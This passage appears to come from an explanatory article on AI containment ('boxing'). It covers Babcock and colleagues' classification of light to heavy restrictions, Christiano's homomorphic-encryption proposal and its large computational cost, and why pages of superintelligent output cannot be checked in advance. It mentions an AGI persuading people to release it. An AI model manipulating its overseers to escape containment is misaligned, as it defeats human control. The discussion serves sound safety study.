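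Babcock and colleagues class restrictions as light, medium or heavy by how much they burden the developers. An off switch within easy reach is a light restriction. Limiting the output to a few multiple-choice questions is a heavy one. It would stop an AGI from persuading people to release it, but it would also severely reduce the AGI's usefulness and make it much harder to develop and study. They doubt that competing AI projects would accept heavy restrictions, and recommend research on lighter ones that would at least reduce the risk.

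Stronger protection against physical side effects also requires far more computation. Christiano proposes running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone who measured the computer's heat or radio waves could learn nothing about what the AI was computing, as long as the encryption held and the secret key stayed elsewhere. But *FHE can't save us*, a later essay on the same idea, estimates that the computation would take between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much work as usual. A job that normally takes one second would take between about 17 minutes and 11.6 days.

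Even with perfect encryption, people would have to decide how much of the output to decrypt and read. Today's assistants write whole pages, and a single page allows about 2^18,000 possible messages, far too many for anyone to check in advance. The coin comparison doesn't help either, because multiplying that number by almost any probability gives more than 1. To trust a page of advice from a superintelligence, people would need evidence about the advice or about the machine that wrote it.
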